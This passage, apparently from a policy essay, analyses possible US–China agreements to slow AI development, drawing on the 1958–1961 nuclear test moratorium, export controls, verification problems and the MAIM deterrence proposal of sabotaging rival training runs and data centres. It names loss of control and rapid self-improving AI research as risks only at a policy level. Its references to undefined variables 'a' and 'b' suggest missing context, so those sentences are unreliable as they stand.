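| Speed limit on self-improvement | A lead that could keep growing | Inspectors or spies inside the developer |

Neither country would gain much by using AI to design a contagious disease, which could spread to its own people, but either might still break an agreement not to. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

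The November understanding on military decisions is also a narrow ban. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither country wants to leave to a machine anyway. Conventional war is a harder case, because an army whose machines choose targets on their own could act faster than one that waits for an officer. A state could also satisfy the wording by having an officer approve each recommendation within a second.

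If the United States and China agreed to test models before release, a developer that skipped the tests would gain only a few weeks of sales, so its rivals would lose little. The other country could run its own tests as soon as the model came out, although nobody could withdraw an open-weight model that failed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that American developers test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. China could adopt the same list and run the tests itself, so neither country would need to show the other its unreleased models. However, such an agreement would leave both countries free to use untested models in secret.

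A speed limit would cover that secret use, and a country that cheated could gain a great deal. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites a report from Anthropic that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision by August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. If both countries agreed to 90-day waits and each new model tripled the speed of research, a country that secretly skipped the waits would gain 60 days of progress per model, or eight months after four models. Most estimates put the entire American lead over China at about eight months, and a government might see military value in such a gain that no fine could offset.

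### Export controls as leverage and as a grievance

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chhabra told the Senate that access to these products is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *2028* cites an analysis that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

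Export controls on chips could help with a slowdown in two ways. They hold Chinese developers back without China's consent, which gives American developers more time to spend on safety. Anthropic thinks closing the loopholes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when that lead is large. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for limits it could verify. Chinese developers would benefit greatly, since their executives say a shortage of chips is one of their main constraints.

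These two uses conflict. If the controls are meant to keep China behind, relaxing them would defeat their purpose, so Beijing has reason to doubt that Washington ever would. The controls give China no reason to make concessions if they will stay in place whatever it does. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States tightened chip restrictions shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, which can't have reassured Beijing.

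A large American lead may also make China less willing to sign, even if Anthropic is right that it gives the United States more influence over the terms. A freeze on capabilities would make that lead permanent, so China might prefer to keep racing. A common ceiling would be fairer to China, because its developers could keep working until they reached it, but American developers would have to stop there and lose their lead.

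The leverage may also be fading. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it succeeds, the United States will have less to offer, and an agreement will be harder to check because Chinese manufacturers would have to build any monitoring features into their own chips.

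### When inspection exposes too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection, which is supposed to make up for mistrust between rivals, is often what stops them from limiting their weapons. An agreement needs enough transparency for each side to see that the other is complying, but inspections can also show a rival where to attack or how weak the inspected state is.

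An agreement is possible only if the transparency needed to detect cheating is no more than each side can safely allow. Iraq in the 1990s is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. To prove that Iraq had no banned weapons, inspectors wanted access to sites belonging to the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. The United States reportedly used information from the inspections to choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. The access that would have satisfied the United States could therefore have endangered Saddam.

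During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree on arms limits when compliance was easy to verify. Satellites could count missile silos, so the 1972 SALT I agreement limited launchers without requiring inspectors. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count, and both countries added thousands of warheads.

A limit on AI research would be hard to verify because the forbidden work resembles permitted work. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is spread widely through the economy. AI fits both descriptions. An inspector would need detailed records from data centres that also serve banks, hospitals and armies.

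At the same time, b is low, for different reasons in each country. American developers would show their training methods to the country most able to copy them. China would reveal how many advanced chips it has, including any it obtained despite export controls, and where they are. Sealed equipment that reports only whether a developer has complied could lower a, which makes it more valuable between governments than between American companies. Until such equipment exists, the two countries are more likely to agree on things each can observe from outside.

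### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and worked out how a worldwide network of monitoring stations could detect explosions. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did not test either. The suspension would start on 31 October, when treaty negotiations would begin.

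All three countries hurried to test before the deadline. They exploded 116 devices in 1958, more than in any earlier year. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November, after the negotiations had opened, and then stopped too. Eisenhower said those tests released the United States from its promise, but that it would still not test.

Nobody built the monitoring network, and no inspectors visited either side. Each government relied on its own seismometers, which picked up shock waves, and its own aircraft, which collected radioactive dust. These could detect most explosions in the atmosphere, but a small one underground could look like an earthquake. An American physicist then calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge cavity could muffle the shock several hundredfold. At Geneva, the United States asked for about 20 inspections of suspicious tremors a year, but the Soviet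 Union offered three because it regarded inspection as a cover for spying.

At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, replied that his country would not test unless the West did. From then on the moratorium rested only on these statements. Meanwhile, scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out dozens of experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy. The American government did not count these experiments as weapons tests. France, which had made no promise to refrain from testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

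In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that they would soon resume testing. The Soviet government announced the decision at the end of August and set off the first bomb on 1 September. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, of about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet test but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year.

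The moratorium had nonetheless lasted almost three years without a treaty, and nobody is known to have broken it with a full-scale test. In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty allows underground tests, so the governments no longer had to agree on inspections.

An AI standstill could fail in similar ways. Developers might rush to finish training before it began, as the three nuclear powers rushed to test weapons before the 1958 moratorium. A government could publicly keep its promise while preparing data, chips and methods to resume training, and its rival would then need months to respond. Some experiments would also be too small to detect, and at least one country or developer would remain outside the agreement.

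But AI would be harder to restrain in several ways. Instruments thousands of miles away could detect an atmospheric test, while a training run produces no comparable signal for a foreign government to measure. Three governments controlled every bomb covered by the moratorium, and none of them earned money from testing. AI developers are companies whose customers and investors expect better models.

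The moratorium also covered only tests, not production. The American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961, to more than 22,000 warheads, because factories could keep producing designs that already worked. A ban on large training runs would have the same gap if developers could keep improving existing models and making more copies of them.

The closest AI equivalent to the 1963 treaty would be a limit on something visible from space, such as new giant data centres. Continuations, a blog, argues that even a rough agreement between the two countries would significantly delay recursive self-improvement, because the process depends on adding massive computing capacity. It responds to doubts about verification by pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other either. But a limit on new data centres would leave existing ones running, and China would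 object to freezing capacity while it has far less than the United States.

### A treaty, a parallel slowdown or threats of sabotage

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and limit how many operations developers may use to train AI. The coalition would track AI chips to verify that developers obey the limits. People could keep using current AI applications.

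Such a treaty would cover the most activity and give each side the strongest grounds for confidence, but it would require the most intrusive inspection, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. It could also take too long to negotiate. The SALT I negotiations took two and a half years. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it would grow about 180-fold in that time, and negotiators would be writing limits for models that no longer mattered.

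In an informal parallel slowdown, each government would restrain its own developers and watch the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they paused nuclear tests in 1958. The United States could require a 60-day wait before developers use new models for research, and China could add a similar wait to its registration process. Neither would need to ratify anything or admit inspectors, and each could lift its restrictions if the other did. The slowdown could start within months, which makes it the most practical way to begin.

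The main weakness of an agreement between the United States and China is that neither side could easily see whether the other had slowed down. American export controls make this worse, because slower Chinese releases might reflect either restraint or a shortage of chips. Washington could not tell which, so it might give Beijing no credit for holding back. Each government could publish the dates on which developers finish, test and start using their models, but the other would have to take most of those dates on trust.

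The third approach relies on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that no great power would let a rival dominate it by building superintelligence. They expect rivals to sabotage such an attempt, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and escalating to physical attacks on data centres if the cyberattacks fail. The threat of sabotage should deter every state from trying to dominate the others. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, agrees that one country's imminent superintelligence would threaten the power of everyone else.

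Deterrence has the advantage that neither side has to trust the other or sign anything. The main objection is that it needs a threshold both sides can recognise. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a rival's progress towards superintelligence takes place inside ordinary data centres, and the two governments might disagree about how close it is. If China believed that an American developer was weeks from a decisive lead, it would have to attack before it could be sure, because the developer might copy the model to other sites while China waited. An accidental failure at a Chinese data centre could also look like American sabotage and provoke retaliation.

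Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest AI-assisted inspections and greater transparency about data centres to reduce such mistakes. But a country that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its data centres, bury them or spread its chips among many sites. Any of these precautions would make a later treaty harder to verify.
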